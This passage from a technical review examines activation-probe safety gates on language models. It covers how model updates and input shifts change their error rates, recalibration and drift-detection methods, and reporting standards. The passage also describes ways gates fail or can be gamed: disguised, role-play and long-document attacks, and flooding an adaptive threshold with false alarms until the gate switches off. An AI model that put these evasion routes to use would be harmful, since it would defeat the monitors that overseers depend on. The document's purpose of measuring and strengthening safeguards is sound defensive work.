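| Llama-3-8B-Instruct to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | −0.0006 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.0 | 74.3% | 69.7% | −0.0040 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | WildGuardMix | 1.2 | 73.2% | 74.1% | −0.0010 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to SFT | WildGuardMix | 5.9 | 71.0% | 89.8% | +0.0030 |
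| OLMo-2-7B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 82.9% | 83.7% | +0.0004 |
| OLMo-2-7B, DPO to instruct | WildGuardMix | 1.1 | 83.1% | 83.5% | 0.0000 |
| Tulu-3-8B, SFT to DPO | WildGuardMix | 0.8 | 82.5% | 77.8% | −0.0007 |
| Tulu-3-8B, DPO to final | WildGuardMix | 0.9 | 82.8% | 81.4% | −0.0001 |

The gate failed closed in eight of the nine first-phase cases. In the second phase, it failed closed in two cases and open in one. None of the 18 probes was stale by Duan's criteria.

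In the most extreme case, the update from Mistral's base model to its instruct version, the average false-positive rate on Aegis 2.0 rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the imagined service with 99,900 benign requests, false alarms would rise from about 1,000 to 15,100. The gate would catch 79 harmful requests instead of 40, but only one firing in 190 would be correct, down from one in 26.

The update from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 had the opposite effect. The gate caught 73.8% of harmful prompts before the update and 36.5% after it, and false positives almost disappeared. An operator who tracked only complaints from blocked users might think the gate had improved.

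A gate's overall false-positive rate can also stay stable while false alarms increase on sensitive topics. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the gate's false-positive rate was 1.2 times as high as before on WildGuardMix, but 2.2 times as high on XSTest's safe prompts, which sound dangerous.

### What determines the direction

Comparing the two phases doesn't cleanly show which kinds of update are risky. Shire and Kim used a written rule to choose the second-phase updates before seeing any evaluation scores, but no such rule survives for the first phase. The phases also differed in prompt format. Every prompt in the first phase was given as plain text, while the instruct models in the second phase received prompts in their usual chat format.

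Token position matters too. In the main second-phase tests, the probes averaged the activations over the user's message. When Shire and Kim instead used the last position of the formatted prompt, none of the nine gates failed closed, and two gates that had previously failed closed or stayed within the limits now failed open. This comparison also changed the layer and the probe's regularisation, so token position may not be the only cause.

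The effect of fine-tuning on a gate seems to depend on the content of the training data. In a controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on either general instructions or PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. After 25 training steps, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general data and 21 times the target with safety data. After 100 steps, it was 1.4 times the target with general data and 10 times with safety data. So a small amount of safety training can disturb a gate more than a larger amount does. Safety training seems to move benign prompts towards the probe's harmful side. Each result comes from a single training run.

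When Shire and Kim replaced the linear probe with a small nonlinear neural network in the first-phase cases, the gate still failed closed in seven of nine cases, compared with eight for the linear probe.

Loosening the target false-positive rate from 1% to 5% helped somewhat. The gate then failed closed in 5 of the 18 cases and failed open in one. Five other cases no longer counted as failures. All five had been fairly close to the limit, with false-positive rates at the 1% target between 2.1 and 3.2 times their old values.

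### Estimating the new false-positive rate

After an update, the operator can measure the new false-positive rate without labelling new prompts. They score the stored benign calibration prompts on the updated model and count how many reach the old threshold. Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses only the mean and standard deviation of those scores.

Let T be the threshold, μ₀ and σ₀ the mean and standard deviation before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ the values after it. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the false-positive rate changes by a factor of

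G = [1 − Φ((T − μ₁)/σ₁)] / [1 − Φ((T − μ₀)/σ₀)].

The check raises an alarm if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Suppose the scores originally have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and T is 2.33. If the update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated rate rises from 1.0% to 6.4%. If only the mean changes, it rises to 3.4%.

Shire and Kim compared this check with alternatives in 156 settings, covering the nine first-phase cases at many layers. A setting counts as damaged if its false-positive rate on separate test prompts at least doubled or fell to half or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test in the table checks for any difference between the old and new distributions of benign scores.

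| Check | Damaged settings flagged | Undamaged settings cleared |
|---|---:|---:|
| Duan's AUROC limits | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test often raised false alarms because scores can change without many benign prompts crossing the threshold. The direct count measures the right quantity but is noisy, because only about 10 of 1,000 calibration prompts are above a 1% threshold and a few more or fewer can change the result considerably. The estimate from the mean and standard deviation uses all 1,000 scores but assumes they are normally distributed. For Qwen2.5, it found only about a third of the damaged layers.

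Changes in the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores also explain most of the failures. In the second phase, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the old benign scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then recalculated the false-positive rate. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 90.5% of 63 settings. In the 22 settings where the rate changed noticeably, the prediction was that close 77% of the time, compared with 41% when they matched only the mean. An update can therefore change the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

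### Re-setting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the operator can score the same benign prompts on the updated model and repeat the original calibration to choose a new threshold, leaving the probe unchanged.

This returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine of Shire and Kim's first-phase cases. An operator who follows the conformal rule also regains the rule's guarantee, as long as the stored prompts are exchangeable with the benign requests the updated service receives. The operator must have kept the prompts themselves, because scores from the old model don't show how the new model represents them.

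Re-setting the threshold does not guarantee the old detection rate. After Mistral's base-to-instruct update, the gate with the new threshold caught 35.1% of harmful prompts on Aegis 2.0, down from 39.6%, and 62.6% on WildGuardMix, down from 71.3%. In the other cases, detection stayed close to its old level or improved. Measuring the detection rate requires labelled harmful prompts.

Setting the threshold from live traffic is less reliable than setting it from known benign prompts. One method keeps the threshold at the same rank among unlabelled requests, for example at the score that 2% of them exceed. This works if the share of harmful requests stays constant. When Shire and Kim raised that share from 1% to 5%, harmful requests took up more of the top ranks and pushed the threshold up. The gate then caught only 21% to 23% of harmful prompts on Aegis 2.0.

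Another method recalculates the mean and standard deviation of each activation coordinate, which the probe uses to standardise its inputs. This works with a mix of harmful and benign prompts like the one in the probe's training data. Live traffic is almost entirely benign, so its mean differs. With such traffic, the false-positive rate was 5 to 24 times the target.

Duan's repair instead uses unlabelled prompts to map the new activations back to the old ones. In all 111 cases where a stale probe needed repair, it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised AUROC above 0.70. Shire and Kim measured the false-positive rate under two versions of this approach. The rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests of one version and in 13 tests of the other. A probe therefore still needs a new threshold after its ranking is repaired.

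All of these methods assume that no one has tampered with the update or the reference prompts. Tampering with either can make a gate miss harmful requests without triggering the usual checks.

### When neither the text nor the weights change

Even with the same model and prompt, activations can differ slightly between runs. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different total. The order can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server processes together.

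Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, tested 768 probes in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with different batch sizes and number formats from those used in training. At the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of the probes' decisions changed. Accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points.

The effect was larger during generation because a tiny numerical difference can change which token the model picks. When the batch size changed under the 16-bit format bfloat16, the two runs had produced different tokens by the twentieth token in 25% of cases. The probes' decisions changed 12.9% of the time when the generated tokens differed between runs, compared with 0.12% to 0.15% when they matched.

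AUROC is a poor measure of stability for individual users here too. It moved by at most 0.05 percentage points because changes in opposite directions largely cancelled out. A user who sends the same request twice could therefore get two different decisions even though the gate's average performance is constant. This should be rare for a gate that reads only the prompt. However, Khatri's classification tasks were movie-review sentiment and spam, and a gate with a 1% false-positive target may have a different share of requests close to its threshold.

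### Small models, benchmarks and real updates

Changed inputs and changed models need different repairs. In Shire and Kim's tests, the updated models still separated harmful from benign prompts well, so a new threshold restored the false-positive rate with little loss in detection. In Bajwa and Poesio's tests on role-play and real conversations, the ranking became much worse, which a new threshold can't fix. For the probes that missed long attacks on Gemini, we can't tell from the published error rates whether a lower threshold would have helped.

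All the evidence on model updates comes from small, open models. The largest model Shire and Kim tested has 9 billion parameters. Bakker and Louizos report that anchored probes withstand fine-tuning better than standard ones in Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The Gemini study covers a large commercial model but changes only the inputs.

Results also differ on how much a frozen probe's AUROC falls after LoRA fine-tuning. Shire and Kim found a median change of about −0.009, compared with −0.037 in Duan's tests. Shire and Kim also report that standard probes in Bakker and Louizos's tests lost 5.1 to 9.7 percentage points on average. The models, data and training all differ between studies, so the cause of the different results is unknown. It would be unsafe to assume that a model update always preserves the probe's ranking of inputs.

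The headline count of eight failures in nine is probably too pessimistic for a routine upgrade, because an operator is unlikely to calibrate a gate on a base model and then deploy it on a chat model. In the four of the 18 cases closest to a routine upgrade, one released instruct model replaced another. One of these gates failed closed, one failed open and two stayed within the limits. With so few cases, the true failure rate could be much higher or lower.

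Shire and Kim's benign prompts also come from public datasets, and they drew the calibration and test prompts from the same source. A real service may receive new kinds of requests while it is changing models, which would make both the rate check and the new threshold less accurate.

Nearly all of these studies measure only whether the gate fires. A model update or a shift in inputs could also weaken the steering that follows. LiSeCo's English-to-Spanish test is one of the few that measured the final text under a shift, and its results depended heavily on the model.

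## Can a gate notice a shift or correct for it?

An operator can correct a gate for a shift if they know how the new inputs differ from the old ones. A gate can detect some shifts without that knowledge, because unfamiliar inputs often produce unusual activations. Neither approach works for every shift, and each replaces exchangeability with its own assumption.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

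Suppose ordinary users send 90% of a service's benign requests and security researchers send 10%. The operator calibrates the gate's threshold for a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000 benign prompts in these proportions. Nine prompts score above it, four from ordinary users and five from researchers, so the gate fires on about 0.4% of ordinary users' requests and 5% of researchers' requests. If researchers later send half of all benign requests, the overall false-positive rate rises to 2.7%, although the requests within each group haven't changed.

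Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, correct for such changes by giving more weight to calibration examples that have become more common. The weight r(x) is the likelihood ratio Q(x)/P(x), where P is the old distribution of inputs and Q the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to any loss that never rises with the setting, which includes false alarms. For a new request x, the operator chooses the smallest threshold τ for which

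(r(x₁)L₁(τ) + … + r(xₙ)Lₙ(τ) + r(x)) / (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x)) ≤ α.

If every ratio is 1, this is the ordinary conformal rule. In the example, each ordinary prompt has weight 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each researcher prompt has weight 0.5/0.1 = 5. The nine prompts above the old threshold have a combined weight of 27.2 out of 1,000, or 2.7%, so the threshold has to rise. When the next request comes from a researcher, at most one researcher prompt can stay above the new threshold.

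Weighting reduces the effective sample size of the calibration set. A common estimate, (Σr)²/Σr², gives 360 for these 1,000 prompts, so the false-positive rate of the resulting threshold varies more than it would with 1,000 prompts from the new mix.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method by predicting the noise of aircraft wing sections from five measurements, aiming for intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time. Ordinary conformal intervals contained it 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after an artificial one. Weighting raised the second figure to 90.8% with the true ratios and 91.0% with estimated ones.

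To estimate the ratio, Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p), up to a constant that cancels. This method needs no labels for the new data, but the ratio is much harder to estimate with thousands of activation coordinates than with five measurements. They suggest using a simpler variable if it accounts for the whole shift, as the user's group does in the example.

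Harmful requests are rare, so live traffic is a reasonable sample of new benign requests for bounding false alarms. To bound misses, the operator needs the ratio for harmful requests, which can't be estimated from traffic without first finding the harmful requests in it.

### Where reweighting stops

Weighted conformal prediction assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. If a new policy forbids requests that the service used to allow, the correct labels for those requests change, but the inputs may not. In that case every likelihood ratio is 1, so reweighting does not change the gate.

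The method also needs calibration examples of every kind of prompt in the new data. Suppose 20% of benign requests now arrive in a language missing from the calibration set, and the gate fires on 30% of them. These requests contribute 6 percentage points to the false-positive rate, which no weighting of the calibration prompts can reveal.

In the formula, such a request has an infinite ratio. The left-hand side is then 1 at any threshold, so the gate can respect the limit only by never firing on that request. For a bound on misses, the gate would always have to fire on it. In the wing-section test, one type of classifier assigned a probability of 1 to an input being new in about 2% of cases, which produced infinite weights. Tibshirani and colleagues capped the probabilities at 0.99, which makes the computation possible but doesn't supply the missing calibration data.

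An operator who doesn't know the new proportions can use a guarantee that covers many of them at once. *Automatically Adaptive Conformal Risk Control* (Blot, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lets the threshold depend on features of the input and bounds the expected loss for a family of reweightings of the old data. If the feature is group membership, the bound holds for any mix of ordinary users and researchers. If the features are a neural network's internal features, it holds for every shift whose likelihood ratio is a linear function of them. Because the family contains only reweightings of the old data, the bound doesn't cover a language absent from that data.

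Tuning the steering strength requires a different method, because stronger steering can raise or lower the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) covers this case under a shift, but assumes that the likelihood ratio has an upper limit and that the operator knows the ratio.

### Paying for gradual drift

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, don't require a likelihood ratio. The operator fixes a weight ωᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration example in advance, for instance giving recent examples more weight. They then choose the smallest setting λ for which

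(ω₁L₁(λ) + … + ωₙLₙ(λ) + 1) / (ω₁ + … + ωₙ + 1) ≤ α.

For losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss on the next example is at most

α + (ω₁d₁ + … + ωₙdₙ) / (ω₁ + … + ωₙ + 1).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of the whole sequence and its distribution after swapping example i with the new one. It is zero for exchangeable data. For independent examples, it is at most twice the distance between the distributions that produced those two examples.

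Suppose the distribution moves by at most 0.01% in total variation from one example to the next, and the operator has 1,000 examples. The table compares equal weights with weights that shrink by 1% or 10% for each step back in time.

| Weights | Total weight | Lowest limit α the rule can meet | Largest penalty for drift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | 1,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 points |
| Shrinking by 1% per step | 99 | 1.0% | 2.0 points |
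| Shrinking by 10% per step | 9 | 10.0% | 0.2 points |

With a limit of 5%, weighting all examples equally guarantees an error rate of at most 15%, and weights that shrink by 1% guarantee at most 7%. Weights that shrink by 10% can't meet the limit unless the gate never fires. Discounting old examples faster lowers the penalty for drift but leaves too little data to certify a strict limit.

Farinhas and colleagues acknowledge that the true penalty is usually unknown. An operator can bound it only by assuming a maximum speed of drift, which may be reasonable for slow changes in ordinary traffic. But harmful requests can change overnight if someone publishes a new way around the gate. The distances may then be close to 1 for every old example, which makes the bound useless.

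### Adjusting the threshold after each error

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the inputs. Their method replaces the fixed limit α with a working level aₜ and updates it after every example:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. For false alarms, the operator recalculates the threshold from the current level for each benign request. A false alarm lowers the level and so raises the threshold, while a correct pass does the opposite.

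Over the first T examples, the average error rate differs from α by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a 1% target, a starting level of 1% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, the bound is 199/T. After 100,000 benign requests, the average false-positive rate is within 0.2 percentage points of 1%, even if someone chose every request to defeat the gate. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this as a weaker guarantee than the usual one, because it covers only the average over the stream.

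The average can be right while the gate fails at particular moments. Three false alarms in a row would lower the level from 1% to −0.485%, and at a negative level the gate never fires. Each benign request then raises the level by 0.005 points, so the gate would stay off for about 97 benign requests, and any harmful requests during that time would get through. Someone could, in principle, cause this on purpose by sending harmless requests that trigger the gate.

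*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift and gives bounds for shorter periods. These bounds are also averages, so they don't guarantee anything about a single request.

Frequent corrections make a gate's error rate less accurate at individual moments, even when nothing has shifted. A gate with a true false-positive rate of exactly 1% would flag about a million of 100 million benign requests, with a standard deviation of roughly 1,000. The adaptive method keeps the total within 199 of a million, so its threshold has to keep moving to cancel chance variation. In *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) prove that an algorithm can match the accuracy of ordinary conformal prediction on stable data, up to a constant factor, if the permitted gap between the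 average error rate and the target after T requests shrinks no faster than 1/√T. They also prove that a tighter constraint necessarily makes the error rate at individual moments less accurate.

The method's main requirement is feedback on whether each prediction was right. Gibbs and Candès tested it on stock-market volatility, where the next day's price provides that feedback. An operator can learn about false alarms by reviewing the requests that triggered the gate, but nobody normally reviews the requests it let through. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) notes that existing methods for adversarial data typically assume the true label is revealed at every step.

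Newer methods relax this assumption. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) handles outcomes that arrive late, and *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) requires only that each label be observed with a fixed probability. An operator could obtain such labels by auditing a random share of requests, but the audits would find few misses. The service in the first section had 25 misses in 100,000 requests, so auditing 1% of its traffic would find one miss in every 400,000 requests on average. The threshold would therefore respond very slowly to a new kind of attack.

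### Detecting unfamiliar activations

Another option is to check whether the probe is being used on inputs like its training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the training activations. It measures how far an activation is from the mean relative to the usual variation in that direction. If two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 units gives a distance of 5 along the first and only 0.5 along the second.

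The operator can set a conformal threshold on this distance so that the detector flags at most 1% of familiar requests on average. This guarantee doesn't limit how many unfamiliar requests the detector misses.

A detector also needs a fallback. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) describes the simplest approach as detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to classify them. A gate that declines to classify a request must still decide how to handle it. Not intervening may be acceptable if the intervention only corrects tone, but if it is meant to stop misuse, not intervening has the same effect as failing to detect the misuse.

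If 20,000 of 100,000 requests suddenly arrive in an unfamiliar language, refusing them would block thousands of legitimate users, and human reviewers probably couldn't keep up. A slower automatic classifier is more practical if the operator has enough compute and the classifier works in that language. If the detector flags 80% of unfamiliar harmful requests and the classifier catches 70% of those, the fallback catches only 56% of unfamiliar harmful requests.

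A probe can also misclassify an activation that resembles its training data. Goyal and Daumé found that jailbreak prompts moved harmful requests much closer to harmless ones in one model's activations. If a disguised request ends up among ordinary benign activations, the detector measures a small distance and the probe gives a low score, so neither flags the request.

A detector can also flag a shift that does little harm to the probe. The truth probes of Bürger and colleagues worked well on German translations, so sending every German statement to a fallback would gain little accuracy.

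### When is such detection possible?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a learner that sees only familiar data can't, in general, find a detector close to the best possible one when familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. The learner never sees the unfamiliar data, so it can't determine which errors in the overlap would be least harmful.

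Even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, detecting the unfamiliar ones can be impossible. Garov and Chaudhuri explain that any finite sample is consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions. A gap between two training activations might contain familiar inputs that the sample missed or unfamiliar ones, and we can't tell which from the sample alone.

This problem goes away if every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one (τ is now a distance, not a threshold). The detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags fewer familiar ones as the training set grows. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that the required sample size has a fixed upper limit if the familiar inputs lie in a region of limited width.

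That limit can be enormous for activations. In a space with 4,096 coordinates, covering a ball of radius 2τ takes at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ balls of radius τ. Real activations may vary in far fewer directions, so detection can be much easier in practice, but the theorem doesn't establish this for any particular model.

These results fit the experience that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors work best on inputs very different from the training data. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable for images whose content and style clearly differ from those in the training data. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm". For a gate, the hard cases are harmful requests worded to resemble benign ones, because the two may not be clearly separated.

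### In-Distribution Steering

An operator can also use the distance to limit the intervention. In-Distribution Steering (IDS) (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, October 2025) adjusts the steering strength so that the edited activation stays typical of the wanted behaviour.

Vogels and colleagues collect activations from prompts on which the model already shows the behaviour. They keep the directions that account for 40% of the variation and measure the Mahalanobis distance in that smaller space. The allowed region contains the 95% of these activations closest to their mean. IDS then moves each new activation along the steering vector to the farthest point inside the region. If the region runs from 3 to 7 along the vector, an activation at 1 moves 6 units and one at 4 moves 3. LiSeCo, by contrast, makes the smallest edit that satisfies its probe.

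If the line along the steering vector never enters the region, IDS moves the activation to the closest point on that line. IDS therefore still edits unfamiliar inputs, but it does not guarantee that the result is typical.

Vogels and colleagues compared IDS with constant steering and with MERA, which steers only when a probe's score crosses a calibrated threshold. The table gives averages over three tests in which the models wrote free text. A positive effect is the net share of unwanted answers that steering corrected, and a negative effect is the share of wanted answers that it lost. More natural text has lower perplexity.

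| Model | IDS: effect | IDS: perplexity | MERA: effect | MERA: perplexity | Constant: effect | Constant: perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49% | 5.96 | 15% | 9.38 | 41% | 5.54 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60% | 3.63 | 49% | 3.80 | 26% | 2.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55% | 4.88 | 5% | 7.41 | 35% | 4.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43% | 5.73 | 16% | 8.89 | 29% | 5.15 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 56% | 3.69 | 31% | 4.53 | 26% | 3.20 |
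| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 4.60 | −6% | 11.93 | 33% | 4.13 |

IDS had the largest average effect on every model, while constant steering produced slightly more natural text. Most of MERA's high perplexity came from one of the three tests, where its text sometimes became meaningless. The comparison may be unfair to MERA because Vogels and colleagues calibrated one of its settings on spam messages and used that setting for all tasks.

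IDS had a smaller lead on seven tasks that need only a one-token answer. Its average rank among four methods was 1.67, compared with 1.93 for MERA. MERA did better on average with Llama-3.1-8B, and IDS made both Qwen models less accurate on MMLU.

These tests don't show how IDS handles a shift in inputs. The "distribution" in its name refers to activations with the desired behaviour, and IDS uses the 95% region to choose how strongly to intervene, not to bound failures. IDS also estimates the region from the last token of each prompt but applies it at every token position, the same kind of mismatch that affected Liu's medical gate.

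### Retraining on newly found failures

When an operator discovers a new kind of attack, they can add examples of it to the training and calibration data. A new conformal threshold then bounds the miss rate for the enlarged mixture of harmful requests. That rate is an average over the mixture, so bounding the miss rate for the new attack alone requires a separate bound and enough fresh examples.

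Neither bound covers attackers who change their methods after the update. For example, training on long prompts nearly eliminated the Gemini attention probe's misses on long attacks but only modestly reduced its misses on disguised ones.

Retraining is still worthwhile because it closes known gaps and can make new failures harder to find. Each round adds evidence only about attacks like those already in the data, so the operator has to test new kinds of attack separately.

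### Why two checks can share a blind spot

A second classifier that runs only on requests the probe has flagged can remove false alarms but can't catch requests the probe misses. To catch those, both classifiers have to run on every request, and the system has to intervene when either one flags it. The combined false-alarm rate can then be as high as the sum of their individual false-alarm rates.

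Suppose the probe misses 10% of harmful requests and the second classifier misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of harmful requests get past both. If the probe misses every request that the classifier misses, 5% get past both, which is no better than using the classifier alone.

The two checks can err on the same requests even when they work differently, because some requests are hard for both. In a hypothetical case, 10% of harmful requests are disguised. The probe misses 2% of plain requests and 82% of disguised ones, while the classifier misses 1% of plain requests and 41% of disguised ones. Within each type of request, their errors are independent.

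| Disguised share of harmful requests | Probe misses | Classifier misses | Product of the two rates | Both miss |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 42% | 21% | 8.8% | 16.8% |

Before the shift, multiplying the two checks' overall miss rates underestimates their combined miss rate by a factor of almost seven. When disguised requests become more common, both checks miss more often and the combined miss rate rises fivefold.

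An operator can bound the combined miss rate directly by fixing the classifier's threshold and setting the probe's with conformal risk control, using a loss of 1 whenever both miss a harmful example. The bound holds when requests have the same mix of plain and disguised as the calibration set. An operator who knows only the two separate miss rates can guarantee, without further assumptions, only that the combined rate is at most the smaller of the two, which is 5% before the shift.

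## How should the limits be reported?

No method for calibrating a gate or detecting shifts works for every input, so a published error rate is useful only if readers can tell which inputs it covers. A report on a gate should first state whether its guarantee is in-distribution, worst-case or limited to activations, and then give the details readers need to check it.

### What a report should contain

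The report should define the property that the gate detects and say who labelled the examples, because a bound on missed "malware requests" covers only what the labellers counted as malware. If a language model did the labelling, readers also need to know how often it agreed with people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous capabilities, has a similar rule for automated graders. Developers must state whether they compared the grader with human experts or another grader, and for full credit they must give the level of agreement.

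The report also has to name the source of the calibration set, because an in-distribution guarantee covers only data from that source, and list which data trained the probe, which set the threshold and which tested the gate. Kramár and colleagues do this for all nine error rates of their Gemini probes. Only two of the nine kinds of data, both short prompts, helped set the threshold. Four kinds, including both sets of long prompts, appeared in neither the standard training data nor the validation data. A reader can therefore see that the long-prompt results measure transfer to a new kind of data, while the multi-turn results come from probes trained on other multi-turn attacks.

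The report should state the gate's model version, layer, token positions and threshold, because changing any of them can change its error rates and an outside tester can't repeat the measurements without them. It should also name the active safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms with different levels of safeguards, so a test of one form doesn't show how the other behaves.

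A report should include both error rates, because a gate can do well on one and badly on the other. Each rate needs an interval to show how precisely it was measured. If a gate catches 95 of 100 harmful requests, the 95% interval for its catch rate is 89% to 98%, but if it catches 950 of 1,000, the interval narrows to 93% to 96%. The report should also include what happens when the gate fires, because a gate that only escalates, like the first classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), can tolerate more false alarms than one that refuses.

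Papers should report results for each shift separately, along with the result for the worst subgroup. Detection rates of 95%, 95%, 95% and 15% on four kinds of input average 75%, but someone trying to get past the gate will use only the fourth kind.

Readers also need the final outcomes with and without the gate, because steering can fail after the gate fires and the model may refuse some requests without steering.

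For an adaptive test, the report should give the time spent, the testers' access to the system and the criterion for success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that outside testers at Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours attacking the model's cyber safeguards. They completed one of the set tasks with prompts tailored to it, but found no new universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that works across many tasks. The attack counts as a success if the criterion is completing any task, but not if it is finding a new universal jailbreak.

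The report should list the kinds of input that nobody tested, so that readers don't assume the gate can handle them. Finally, it should name the changes that would make the claim no longer valid, such as a model update, a new policy, a new chat format or a new group of users. A model update, for example, can multiply false alarms while the probe's ranking of inputs stays almost the same.

An expiry date is also useful, because an operator may not notice a shift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) uses one month as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer has to notice rising risk and respond before the risk crosses a threshold. If an operator has a month, checking the gate twice a year is not often enough.

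### Rewriting three overclaims

All numbers in the rewritten claims below are invented.

A developer whose steering method comes with a theorem might write that the model is "guaranteed safe". The developers of LiSeCo and BarrierSteer don't claim this, and both acknowledge that their proofs don't cover the generated text. A supportable version would be:

> After each edit, the probe's score at layer 14 is at most 0.1 for any input. This doesn't guarantee that the text is harmless. On 2,000 held-out English chat prompts, two human raters judged 31 of the steered responses toxic (1.6%, 95% interval 1.1% to 2.2%). We have no bound for other kinds of prompt.

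The first sentence can be worst-case because it concerns only activations. The third is an in-distribution estimate of how often the text is toxic.

"Our probe achieves 99% AUROC" gives no threshold, so it doesn't describe a gate at all. It could become:

> On prompts from the tuning sources, the AUROC is 0.99. At the threshold in use, the gate fires on 780 of 1,000 harmful prompts (78%, 95% interval 75% to 80%) and 60 of 5,000 benign ones (1.2%, 0.9% to 1.5%). At the same threshold, it fires on 123 of 300 harmful multi-turn conversations (41%, 36% to 47%).

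The revised report keeps the original number but also shows that the gate misses more than a fifth of familiar harmful prompts and more than half of the conversations.

"We found no failures" could describe a week of expert attacks or ten prompts typed in by the developer. It may also combine two different kinds of test, which the rewritten claim should separate:

> The gate fired on all 600 harmful prompts we drew at random from the test source, so its miss rate on that source is below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Four testers, who could see refusals but not the probe's scores, spent 80 hours trying to obtain working instructions for any of 12 tasks, and none succeeded. This second result doesn't bound the success rate of other attacks.

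Only the random sample supports a statistical bound. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar warning, added six days after publication, that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

### A completed template

The next table is a full report for an imaginary gate on a chat assistant. Every entry is invented, but the intervals follow from the counts.

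| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | In-distribution, for false alarms only: the gate fires on at most 1% of benign requests like those in the calibration set, averaged over possible calibration sets. No guarantee for misses and no worst-case guarantee. |
| Property | A request for code or instructions whose main use is to break into or damage a computer. |
| Labels | Two security analysts labelled every example and agreed on 94%. A third decided the rest. |
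| Training data | 3,000 harmful prompts written by contractors and 3,000 benign prompts from users, all in English. |
| Calibration data | 5,000 benign first messages from March 2026, one per user. |
| Model and safeguards | Assistant 4.2, build 0311, with its standard system prompt and no other classifier. |
| Probe | Linear, layer 16, average over the tokens of the user's message, without chat markers. |
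| Threshold | 2.41, the 50th-highest calibration score. |
| Action | Steer towards refusal for the whole answer. |
| False positives | 44 of 4,000 new benign prompts from the same month: 1.1% (0.8% to 1.5%). |
| True positives | 510 of 600 new contractor prompts: 85% (82% to 88%). |
| Shift: German translation | 160 of 200 harmful prompts caught: 80% (74% to 85%). |
| Shift: role-play | 104 of 200 caught: 52% (45% to 59%). |
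| Shift: request at the end of a long document | 46 of 200 caught: 23% (18% to 29%). |
| Worst benign subgroup | Security researchers: 27 false alarms in 300 prompts, 9% (6% to 13%). |
| Harmful answers to the 600 contractor prompts | Without the gate, 240: 40% (36% to 44%). With it, 78: 13% (11% to 16%). |
| Refusals of the 4,000 benign prompts | Without the gate, 20: 0.5% (0.3% to 0.8%). With it, 56: 1.4% (1.1% to 1.8%). |
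| Adaptive test | Three testers, 60 hours in total. They saw answers but not scores. Success meant an answer that an analyst confirmed would work. They succeeded on 7 of 20 tasks, the first time after two hours. |
| Registered prediction | At least 70% of harmful prompts caught under each shift. Correct for German, wrong for role-play and long documents. |
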